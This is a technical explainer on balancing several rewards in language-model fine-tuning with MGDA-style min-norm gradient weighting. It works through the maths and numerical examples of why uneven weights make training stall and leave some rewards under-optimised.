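# Balancing several rewards in fine-tuning with min-norm gradient methods such as MGDA, and why some rewards end up under-optimised

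## Training one model on several rewards

In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The parameters are the numbers that determine the model's output. Developers guide the adjustment with a reward, which is a score for one quality of that output. They usually want more than one quality: a chat assistant should be helpful and harmless, and a model that solves mathematics problems should be correct and concise. Each quality has its own reward, and all the rewards act on the same parameters.

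Developers usually combine several rewards by giving each a fixed weight before training starts and adding them up. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, instead recomputes the weights at every training step to find an update that improves all the rewards together. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to deep neural networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, and others have since applied it to language models. In practice, however, the weights can become very uneven, and training can stall while some rewards could still be improved substantially.

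### Learning from a reward, or from preference pairs

The standard method for training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune the model on human demonstrations and keep a frozen copy as a reference. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The gap between two scores corresponds to a probability of preference. At a gap of 0, annotators are equally likely to prefer either response, and at a gap of 2, they prefer the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. In the last stage, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to raise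 the scores. Where a program can check the output, as with a mathematical answer, the result of that check can replace the reward model's score.

That last stage relies on a policy gradient, where "policy" means the model being trained. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simplifies the update to the direction in parameter space that makes a sampled response more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. That number is usually the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than the average for the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, computes the advantage by sampling several responses to one prompt, subtracting their mean score from each score and dividing by their standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer has an advantage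 of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward's gradient.

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, so an unconstrained optimiser will find odd outputs that score well but read badly. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the frozen reference. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning, where a program checks the answers, drop the penalty.

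*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, known as DPO, which trains the model on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(m), with m = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

where π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin m grows as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, relative to the reference. Differentiating the loss shows that each pair acts on the parameters with strength βσ(−m). At the start m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5; once m reaches 3 it is below 0.05. Pairs that the model already orders by a wide margin thus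 contribute little gradient, and a preference dataset that the model has largely learned produces a short gradient as a whole.

### Where several rewards come from

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of two rewards used to train one model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) collected a separate preference dataset for each and found that the two often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has annotators rank the same pair of responses twice, once for each quality. In its example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the more complete and better organised answer ranks higher on helpfulness but lower on harmlessness.

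One could merge the two datasets and train a single reward model on both. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested this with 54 small reward models, some trained on helpfulness data, some on harmlessness data and some on the mixture. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. On average, they correctly judged only 57% of the items that at least one specialist got right in helpfulness tasks, and 62% in harmlessness tasks. On any two-way comparison, a coin flip would get half of those items right. The models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so larger reward models may do better with a mixture.

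*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports two baselines, each trained on one reward alone, that show how strongly helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Both started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B that scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Training on helpfulness alone raised the helpfulness score to 9.52 but lowered harmlessness to −11.77. Training on harmlessness alone raised the harmlessness score to 13.05 but lowered helpfulness to −7.21. The share of harmless responses, initially 69%, fell to 39% after helpfulness training and rose above 99% after harmlessness training.

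*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a mathematics model on two rewards, one for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). It treats length as secondary, because a short wrong answer has no value. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a model's call to an external tool is correct and whether it has the right format. For DPO, *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) takes one dataset of responses rated from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and turns it into four sets of preference pairs.

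### The weighted sum

An optimiser needs one update, so something has to merge the signals. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum "the dominant practical workaround":

r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_m r_m,

with weights that the developer chooses before training. This is fixed weighting, also known as linear scalarisation. In GRPO, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets out, the standard approach adds up the rewards first and computes the advantage from the total. With DPO there are no explicit rewards to add, so the developer takes a weighted sum of the losses.

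The weights are hard to interpret because rewards come in different units. Suppose a long response scores 6 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, while a short one scores 3 and 1. With both weights at 1, the totals are 6 and 4, and training favours the long response. Dividing every helpfulness score by ten does not change how responses rank on helpfulness, but the totals become 0.6 and 1.3, and training favours the short response. Equal weights therefore describe a preference only once the scales are known. The sum also gives the same total to a response that scores 1 and 0 on two equally weighted rewards and to one that scores 0 and 1, so training does not distinguish them. The shape of the available trade-offs further limits which compromises fixed weights can reach.

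### One gradient per reward

The alternative is to keep the rewards apart until the moment of the update. Give each reward i a loss L_i that training should lower. In reinforcement learning L_i is the negative of the expected reward, or of the surrogate objective that the algorithm uses in its place; in DPO it is the loss on the preference pairs for that quality. The per-reward gradient g_i is the gradient of L_i with respect to the model's parameters θ. It points in the direction in which L_i rises fastest, so the update subtracts:

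θ_new = θ − ηd, with d = α_1 g_1 + α_2 g_2 + … + α_m g_m.

Here η is the step size, and the weights α_i are non-negative and sum to one. For a small step, L_i changes by about −η(d·g_i). The inner product d·g_i is the first-order progress on reward i, so the reward improves when it is positive and gets worse when it is negative.

Papers use different sign conventions for the update. Sener and Koltun subtract the combined gradient, as does *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022). Li and colleagues maximise objectives and add it, as do Fang and colleagues. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) includes the minus sign in d and then adds d. These differences don't affect the methods, and every formula from here on subtracts the combined gradient.

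Fang and colleagues leave the KL penalty out of the separate objectives and add its gradient once, after combining the reward gradients. In DPO, each loss contains the reference model, so the gradient for each reward includes a pull towards that model.

The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of their gradients, so fixed weighting is the special case in which the α_i never change. (GRPO on a summed reward departs from this slightly because it also divides by the standard deviation of the total reward for each prompt.) An algorithm that computes each gradient separately can choose new weights at every step.

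Whether that matters depends on the angles between the gradients. Two of them conflict when their inner product is negative, or equivalently when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, the test used in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). A step along one then harms the other. Take a model with only two parameters and the gradients g_1 = (1, 0) and g_2 = (−2, 2). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. The outcome of a step depends on the weights:

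| α_1 | α_2 | Update d | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | (−0.50, 1.00) | −0.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.10, 0.60) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | (0.34, 0.44) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.70 | −1.00 |

Equal weights make reward 1 worse, because g_2 is almost three times as long as g_1 and dominates the average. A weight of 0.9 on reward 1 makes reward 2 worse. Any α_1 strictly between 2/3 and 4/5 improves both, and d is then a common descent direction, an update that lowers every loss if the step is small enough. Such a direction can still exist when gradients conflict, but a narrower range of weights produces one.

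### Pareto optimal and Pareto stationary points

With several losses, there is rarely a single best model, so models are compared by dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and strictly better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, so any further improvement on one reward must make another worse. The loss values of all Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front. A very helpful but somewhat risky assistant and a cautious but less helpful one can both be Pareto optimal, and the definition does not rank one above the other.

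Nobody can check Pareto optimality for a large network, since that would require a comparison with every other setting of the parameters. Gradient methods aim at a local condition. A point is Pareto stationary if some non-negative weights that sum to one make the combined gradient vanish:

α_1 g_1 + α_2 g_2 + … + α_m g_m = 0.

Equivalently, no direction d has a positive inner product with every g_i, so to first order no step improves all the rewards. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) gives a one-parameter example with the losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)². At θ = ½ the gradients are ½ and −½, which cancel under equal weights. This point is also Pareto optimal, because a move in either direction lowers one loss and raises the other.

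Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary (for smooth losses without constraints), but a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal. One reason, which also applies to a single loss, is that a zero gradient may mark a saddle point or a maximum. The second reason arises only with several losses and matters more here. If a single g_i is zero, setting α_i = 1 and every other weight to 0 makes the combined gradient zero, whatever the remaining gradients are. *Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) uses this case, with one gradient at zero and the other not, in a proof about where MGDA can end.

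A two-parameter example shows how weak a condition Pareto stationarity is. Let L_1 = ½x² and L_2 = ½(y − 1)². The losses share no parameter, and the only Pareto optimal point is x = 0, y = 1, where both are zero. But every point with x = 0 is Pareto stationary, because L_1 is already at its minimum there (g_1 = 0) and no step can reduce both losses. One such point is x = 0, y = −100, where L_2 is about 5,100 and raising y would reduce it without changing L_1.

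Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, state that Pareto stationarity guarantees Pareto optimality when all the losses are convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and every weight in the combination of gradients that sums to zero is positive. The example meets the first condition but not the second. Language-model losses are not convex in the parameters, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them anyway. Something close to the example's single zero gradient also occurs in ordinary training. A model that passes a format check on practically every response has almost no gradient left for format, so it is close to Pareto stationary however poor its answers are.

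Before training reaches such a point, a range of weights can improve every reward, as the table above shows. With α_1 = 0.70, both rewards improve, but reward 2 improves ten times as fast as reward 1. With α_1 = 0.78, both improve again, but reward 1 gains more. The remaining questions are how an algorithm should choose the weights at each step and which rewards fare worse as a result.

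## How MGDA finds an update that improves every reward

At every training step, MGDA chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless this shortest gradient is zero, a small enough step along it improves every reward, and all the rewards with a positive weight improve at the same rate.

### From engineering design to deep learning

Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, extended ordinary gradient descent to several objectives. The user supplies neither weights nor an order of importance, and with a single objective the method reduces to steepest descent. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018), in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization*, restate the problem that it solves at each step, which is to find the movement v that minimises

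max_i (g_i·v) + ½‖v‖².

The first term is the rate of change of the worst-affected loss, and the second keeps v from growing without limit. The solution is v = −(α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m), where the weights α_i are non-negative and sum to one. The weights are calculated from the gradients rather than chosen in advance.

Désidéri reached the same update by looking for the weights directly. The name MGDA comes from *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, his 2009 report for the French research institute INRIA on design problems that span several engineering disciplines. In that report, MGDA is the first, cooperative phase, in which all the criteria improve. When they can no longer all improve together, the designer may stop or begin a competitive phase, in which the disciplines trade gains and losses like players in a game. In *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective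 optimization*, Désidéri (2012) proved that the method converges to a Pareto stationary point. That paper's short reference list does not include Fliege and Svaiter, so the two lines of work probably developed separately.

Some early applications had very few parameters. In *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014) tuned the frequency and amplitude of a control in a simulated flow. They treated the value of the cost function at each of several moments as a separate objective, so that a better average could not hide a worse value at one moment.

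Sener and Koltun applied MGDA to neural networks with up to 40 tasks and millions of shared parameters, which meant overcoming two obstacles. Existing solvers for the geometric problem were designed for many points in two or three dimensions, but the points here were a few gradients in millions of dimensions. Each task also needed its own backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient, so training time grew with the number of tasks.

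### The min-norm problem and its dual

In the notation used so far, MGDA solves the min-norm problem

minimise ‖α_1 g_1 + … + α_m g_m‖², with every α_i ≥ 0 and α_1 + … + α_m = 1,

and uses the resulting combination d as the update.

Geometrically, each gradient is an arrow from the origin, and the weighted combinations fill the convex hull of the arrow tips, which is a line segment for two gradients and a filled triangle for three. The update d is the point of the hull closest to the origin. If the hull contains the origin, d is zero and the current parameters are, by definition, Pareto stationary.

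The picture does not yet explain why a short combination should be good for the rewards. The explanation lies in a second problem, the dual, which Vári-Kakas and colleagues state alongside the first. Among all directions u of length at most one, it seeks the one with the best worst-case progress:

maximise over u the smallest of g_1·u, …, g_m·u.

For any such u and any set of weights, the smallest of the numbers g_i·u is at most their weighted average. That average equals the inner product of u with the combined gradient, so it is at most the combined gradient's length. The length of every weighted combination is therefore an upper limit on how fast the worst-off reward can improve, and the shortest combination gives the lowest limit, ‖d‖. The direction d/‖d‖ reaches this limit, as the next proof shows, so no other direction of the same length improves the worst-off reward faster. Fliege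 and Svaiter's problem has the same solution because it differs only in limiting the step's length with a penalty instead of a cap.

### Why every reward improves

The central result is that the shortest vector d in the hull satisfies

d·g_i ≥ ‖d‖² for every i, with equality wherever α_i > 0.

The proof needs only the fact that d is the shortest. Pick any gradient g_i and move a fraction t of the way from d towards it. The new point, d + t(g_i − d), still lies in the hull, so it cannot be shorter than d. Its squared length is

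‖d‖² + 2t d·(g_i − d) + t²‖g_i − d‖².

For this to be at least ‖d‖², the last two terms must have a non-negative sum. Dividing that sum by t and letting t shrink to zero gives 2d·(g_i − d) ≥ 0, or d·g_i ≥ ‖d‖².

The equality follows from writing ‖d‖² as d·d and expanding one factor, which gives ‖d‖² = α_1(d·g_1) + … + α_m(d·g_m). The right-hand side is a weighted average of the products d·g_i, each of which is at least ‖d‖², so it can equal ‖d‖² only if every product with a positive weight equals ‖d‖².

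Therefore, either d is zero and the model is already at a Pareto stationary point, or ‖d‖² is positive and a small enough step improves every reward. In the second case, a reward with zero weight at that step isn't getting worse. It improves at least as fast as the others, because the step that improves them also improves it.

In the language-model literature, Li and colleagues prove this equality as Theorem 3.1, which states that the ratio of the gains on any two objectives with weights strictly between 0 and 1 approaches one as the step size shrinks. Fiorini and colleagues proved it eleven years earlier for the case in which the nearest point on the flat surface through all the arrow tips lies inside the hull. *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization*, another report on the method, describes the rates of change as "often equal by construction". "Often" is accurate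 because rewards with zero weight can improve faster.

The guarantee holds only for an infinitesimal step, and a real step can overshoot. To prevent this, Fliege and colleagues start with a step size of 1 and halve it until every loss has fallen by a sufficient amount. They prove that the halving always ends, at a size that depends on how sharply the gradients change from point to point. Language-model training usually has no such check. Li and colleagues, for example, lower the learning rate on a preset schedule.

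Progress also slows as training goes on. Each reward with a positive weight gains about η‖d‖² per step, so when d is ten times shorter, the gain is a hundred times smaller. For non-convex losses, Fliege and colleagues show that the shortest d found in the first k steps is at most a constant divided by √k, the same worst-case rate as for ordinary gradient descent on one loss. Reaching a d ten times shorter can therefore take a hundred times as many steps. The process leads only to Pareto stationarity, which a model can reach while one of its rewards is still poor.

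### The formula for two gradients

With two rewards there is a single unknown, α_1, since α_2 = 1 − α_1. The combined gradient is g_2 + α_1(g_1 − g_2), and its squared length is

‖g_2‖² + 2α_1 g_2·(g_1 − g_2) + α_1²‖g_1 − g_2‖².

This is a parabola in α_1 that opens upwards. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

α_1 = (g_2 − g_1)·g_2 / ‖g_1 − g_2‖².

For example, the long gradient g_1 = (10, 0) and the short gradient g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, conflict because their inner product is −6. The numerator of α_1 is 1 + 6 = 7 and the denominator is 10.6² + 0.8² = 113, so α_1 = 7/113 ≈ 0.062 and α_2 ≈ 0.938. The update is d ≈ (0.057, 0.750). Its inner product with each gradient is about 0.57, which is also its squared length, consistent with the theorem.

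If the formula returns an invalid weight, below 0 or above 1, Sener and Koltun clip it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This gives the exact answer because the parabola rises steadily on either side of its lowest point, so the best permitted weight is the one closest to that point. Geometrically, the point closest to the origin on the line through the two arrow tips lies beyond one of the tips, so that tip is the closest point on the segment between them.

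Reversing the sign of one coordinate in the example shows when a weight clips to zero. With g_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the inner product of the gradients is positive, at 6. The formula gives α_1 = −5/89, which clips to 0, so the update is g_2 alone. Reward 2 makes progress of 1 and reward 1 makes progress of 6, although its weight is zero. In general, a weight clips to zero when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds the squared length of the shorter one. The shorter gradient then gets all the weight, and following it improves the other reward more than its own.

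When two gradients conflict, their inner product is negative, which makes both weights positive, so the weights never need clipping. Vári-Kakas and colleagues therefore write the formula without clipping for gradients at an obtuse angle.

### Three or more gradients

With more than two rewards, there is no equally short formula. Désidéri's group found the calculation awkward, and Fiorini and colleagues call it the main limitation of the original method. Later versions built a set of perpendicular vectors from the gradients, one at a time, and stopped once the resulting direction also improved the remaining criteria. The result depended on the order in which the gradients were added. With some orders, the procedure could get stuck before finding either a common descent direction or a Pareto stationary point, and it then had to solve the original min-norm problem.

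Sener and Koltun's solver avoids this. It starts from the matrix M of inner products, whose entry M_ij is g_i·g_j. The squared length of any combination is the sum of α_i α_j M_ij over all pairs, and the progress on reward i is the sum of M_ij α_j over all j. Once M is available, the solver no longer needs the gradients, so its work does not depend on the size of the model. It uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a convex function under simple constraints:

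1. Start with equal weights.
2. Compute the progress on every reward under the current weights and find the reward with the least.
3. Shift weight towards that reward. The two-gradient formula, applied to the current combination and that reward's gradient, gives the size of the shift that makes the new combination shortest.
4. Repeat until the shift is close to zero or the number of iterations reaches a limit.

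With two gradients, the first iteration gives the exact answer. In the example, equal weights produce the combination (4.7, 0.4), with progress of 47 on reward 1 and −2.5 on reward 2. The solver therefore moves 0.876 of the way from this combination to g_2, which lowers α_1 from 0.5 to 0.062.

A third gradient makes the calculation longer. Add g_3 = (0, 2) to the original pair. The exact weights are 0.062, 0.938 and 0, since the update from the first two gradients already gives reward 3 progress of 1.5. Frank–Wolfe has to work the third weight down from one third:

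| Iterations | α_1 | α_2 | α_3 | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 | Progress on reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 31.33 | −1.13 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.898 | 0.051 | −0.29 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.890 | 0.050 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.903 | 0.044 | −0.15 | 0.66 | 1.62 |
| Exact solution | 0.062 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.50 |

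After three iterations the weights look close to the exact ones, but the update would make reward 1 slightly worse. The guarantee that every reward improves holds for the exact solution, and may fail if the iteration limit is too low. Sener and Koltun report that in their experiments the solver typically converged in a modest number of iterations and had a negligible effect on training time.

Different weights can also produce the same d, which is always unique. For example, if one gradient is the average of two others, moving weight from it to those two in equal parts leaves d unchanged. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* adds a small penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, which makes the weights unique and prevents a tiny change in the gradients from causing a large jump in them.

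The steps before the solver starts take more computation than the solver itself. Because M is symmetric, m rewards require m(m + 1)/2 inner products, as *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) notes: 3 for two rewards, 10 for four and 820 for forty. With four objectives, Vári-Kakas and colleagues found this overhead negligible compared with the model's forward and backward passes.

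The backward passes take more computation. Training a network to recognise 40 facial attributes took Sener and Koltun 429.9 hours on one graphics processor with the exact method. A shortcut that needs only one backward pass for all the tasks cut the time to 16.1 hours.

Memory is also a constraint, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes. Li and colleagues save space by using only the gradients of the last layer. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* instead builds up the matrix of inner products layer by layer, without storing all the gradients in full. This matrix determines the weights, and one more backward pass on the weighted sum of the losses then produces d.

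### Very unequal weights, equal progress

In the two-gradient example, MGDA gives reward 2 about fifteen times the weight of reward 1. Someone who watched only the weights during training might conclude that the algorithm had all but abandoned reward 1. Yet the two rewards improve at exactly the same rate. Other weights for the same two gradients show how delicate this balance is:

| α_1 | α_2 | Update d | Length of d | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 | Worst progress per unit of length |
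|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.950 | (−0.07, 0.76) | 0.76 | −0.70 | 0.65 | −0.92 |
| 0.062 (MGDA) | 0.938 | (0.057, 0.750) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.100 | 0.900 | (0.46, 0.72) | 0.85 | 4.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | (4.70, 0.40) | 4.72 | 47.00 | −2.50 | −0.53 |

Equal weights produce by far the longest update and a very large gain on reward 1, but they reduce reward 2. Both rewards improve only if α_1 lies between about 0.057 and 0.143, a range so narrow that a developer choosing fixed weights would be unlikely to hit it by chance. The MGDA value of α_1 is near the lower end of this range. The last column illustrates the dual problem. For a step of a given length, the MGDA weights improve the worse-off reward more than any other weights do.

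The progress on each reward has two parts, one from its own gradient and one from the other's. For reward 1, its own gradient contributes 0.062 × 100 ≈ 6.19, and the conflict with g_2 takes away 0.938 × 6 ≈ 5.63. For reward 2, its own gradient contributes 0.94 and the conflict takes away 0.37. The net progress is 0.57 for both rewards. A long gradient can contribute a lot to its own reward with very little weight, because that contribution depends on its squared length. It is therefore useful to monitor d·g_i during training, along with the weight α_i. Computing d·g_i from the matrix of inner products takes almost no extra work.

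Equal progress also depends on the model moving along d. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, like most people who train language models, pass the combined gradient to the Adam optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. In the example, it would turn (0.057, 0.750) into a step along (1, 1). The rewards would then improve unequally, because the inner products with this step are 10 for reward 1 and 0.2 for reward 2. With a slightly different second gradient, (−0.8, 0.6), both coordinates of d are still positive, so Adam's first step is still along (1, 1). Its inner product with g_2 is now −0.2, so reward 2 gets worse. Later steps also depend on Adam's running averages of past gradients, so the guarantee for d does not necessarily hold for them either.

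Even when the model follows d exactly, both rewards improve by the same amount, 0.57, but that is a very different share of what each could have gained. A step of the same length along g_1 alone would improve reward 1 by 7.5, so reward 1 gets less than 8% of its possible gain. Reward 2 could gain at most 0.75 from a step of that length, so it gets about 75%. If the reward with the longer gradient also has the most room to improve, equal progress leaves it under-optimised.

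## Why the weights become lopsided and training stalls

In the running example, reward 2 gets 94% of the weight because its gradient is short. A gradient can be short because the reward uses small units or because the model has little left to gain on it, and the min-norm weights are the same in both cases. A weight can also be exactly zero, which is usually less harmful than it looks. All of this happens even with exact gradients, which are computed from all the training data rather than a sample.

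### Scale: the shorter gradient gets the larger weight

Subtracting one weight from the other in the two-gradient formula gives

α_2 − α_1 = (‖g_1‖² − ‖g_2‖²) / ‖g_1 − g_2‖².

The denominator is positive, so the shorter gradient gets the larger weight whatever the angle between the two gradients. Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning*, prove the same result and cover the clipped cases, where the longer gradient has a weight of zero. For perpendicular gradients, the weights are inversely proportional to the squared lengths. A gradient ten times as long as the other then gets a hundredth of the other's weight, and its contribution to the update, α_i g_i, is a tenth as long.

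The length of a gradient depends on the units of its reward. The table shows how the running example, with g_1 = (10, 0) and g_2 = (−0.6, 0.8), changes if a developer divides or multiplies every score of reward 1 by ten. Progress on reward 1 is in the original units throughout.

| Scores of reward 1 | g_1 | α_1 | α_2 | Update d | Progress on reward 1 | Progress on reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
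| Divided by 10 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | (0.200, 0.400) | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Unchanged | (10, 0) | 0.062 | 0.938 | (0.057, 0.750) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Multiplied by 10 | (100, 0) | 0.006 | 0.994 | (0.006, 0.795) | 0.06 | 0.63 |

The model and the ranking of its responses are the same in every row. Fixed weights are also sensitive to units, but multiplying a reward by ten gives it ten times the influence on a weighted sum, whereas under MGDA it loses influence. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* lists linearity under scaling as the property MGDA lacks. A plain average has this property, so each gradient contributes to it in proportion to its length.

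GRPO removes differences in scale between the rewards if it computes a separate advantage for each one. The gradients can still differ in length, for instance when one reward gives the same score to every response on most prompts.

The bias towards short gradients matters more because a gradient's length may not show how much its reward can still improve. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) compared gradient sizes with later increases in training reward for language models that learn several tasks at once. Within a task, larger gradients tended to accompany larger gains, but this did not hold across tasks. If the same is true of rewards, comparing their gradient lengths is a poor way to tell which reward has more to gain.

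Differences in scale can also force very small steps. Chen, Tang and Yang (2022), in *A Barzilai-Borwein Descent Method for Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, give an example with two losses, 100(x − 50)² + 100(y + 50)² and ½x² + ½y². At the point (1, 0) their gradients are (−9800, 10000) and (1, 0). MGDA gives the first a weight of about 0.00005, and both losses start to fall at the same rate, about 0.51. However, the first loss curves so sharply that any step size above 0.01 would make it rise. A safe step therefore moves the parameters by less than 0.01, while the nearest Pareto optimal point is 0.71 away. The second loss would still fall with a far larger step, but the first loss limits the step size for both.

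### Convergence: a nearly finished reward holds back the others

Now keep g_1 = (10, 0) and shrink g_2 without turning it, as might happen when the model approaches the optimum of reward 2:

| Length of g_2 | α_1 | α_2 | Length of d | Progress on each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0619 | 0.9381 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.0060 | 0.9940 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 | 0.0080 | 0.000064 |

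The gradient of reward 1 is as long in the last row as in the first, yet reward 1 improves almost 9,000 times more slowly. The weights still keep the two rates of improvement equal, as the theorem requires, so reward 1 improves slowly because reward 2 can no longer improve quickly.

This happens with any number of rewards. Each gradient lies in the convex hull, and d is the shortest vector in that hull, so d is never longer than the shortest gradient and shrinks to zero if any one gradient does.

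Equal progress also determines how under-optimised a reward can end up. As long as both weights stay positive and the steps are tiny, the two losses fall by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Training stops for both when the loss closer to its minimum reaches it. If loss 1 starts 3 above its minimum and loss 2 starts 1 above its own, training stops after both have fallen by 1, with loss 1 still 2 above its minimum.

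Li and colleagues advise against plain MGDA for language models, for one reason because requiring equal progress on every objective limits improvement on the others when one is nearly optimal. However, their run with plain MGDA improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a nearly optimal reward does not always stop training early. When it does, likely causes are preference pairs that the model already orders by a wide margin and format checks that it nearly always passes.

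One experiment in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* treats every training image as a separate objective and combines 32 gradients at each step. The effect should be severe here, because a single image that the network already classifies with confidence can shrink the whole update. On CIFAR-10 images, MGDA reached a test accuracy of 32.9%, compared with 47.7% for a plain average of the gradients. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 85.2% and 96.3%. The experiment tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so updates that were shorter by a constant factor would not explain the gap. The paper attributes it to MGDA's sensitivity to small gradients. This problem has fewer chances to arise with two to four rewards than with a batch of 32 images.

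### Corner solutions: a weight of zero

If three rewards have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), the shortest vector in their convex hull is d = (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the first two, so the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The progress on the three rewards is 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Reward 3 has zero weight, but d points in the same direction as its gradient, so no other step of that length would improve it faster. A zero weight in a training log therefore doesn't necessarily mean that MGDA is neglecting that reward.

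A reward's weight is even less closely connected to how much that reward improves than this suggests. If the developer divides reward 3 by ten, its gradient becomes (0.3, 0.3), which is now the shortest vector in the hull. Its weight jumps from 0 to 1, and the other two weights drop to 0. The update becomes (0.3, 0.3), which is shorter than before but has the same direction, so all three rewards improve in the same proportions as under the old weights.

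Shorter gradients are guaranteed to get more weight only when there are two rewards. With three or more, the shortest gradient can get zero weight. For the gradients (10, 1), (−10, 1) and (0, 2), MGDA weights the first two equally, which cancels their horizontal parts and gives d = (0, 1). The third gradient is much the shortest but gets zero weight, and reward 3 still improves twice as fast as the others.

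A reward with zero weight is therefore not necessarily neglected. As the last section showed, it gains at least as much as the others to first order. But this guarantee is relative, so if d is tiny because one of the other rewards has converged, the guaranteed gain is tiny too. The guarantee also depends on conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet.

The step must be small enough. In the example with (3, 3), suppose loss 3 has a second derivative of 200 along d, while losses 1 and 2 each have a second derivative of 1. At a step size of 0.1, losses 1 and 2 each fall by about 0.05, but loss 3 overshoots its minimum along that line and rises by 0.2. With exact gradients, this corrects itself at the next step, because the gradient of loss 3 now conflicts with the old direction and the solver has to give it a positive weight.

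The model must also move along d, and the last section showed that with Adam it generally doesn't. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, name Adam's memory of past steps as one of two causes. With the usual settings, Adam's running average is 90% old average and 10% new direction, so the model can keep moving in a direction that once reduced every loss but no longer does. The other cause is the rescaling of each coordinate, which can also harm a reward with zero weight. For example, if the third gradient were (4, −1) instead, the update would still be (0.5, 0.5), the third weight would still be zero, and progress on reward 3 would be 1.5. But if Adam enlarged the second coordinate five times as much as the first, the model would move along (0.5, 2.5), and progress on reward 3 would be −0.5.

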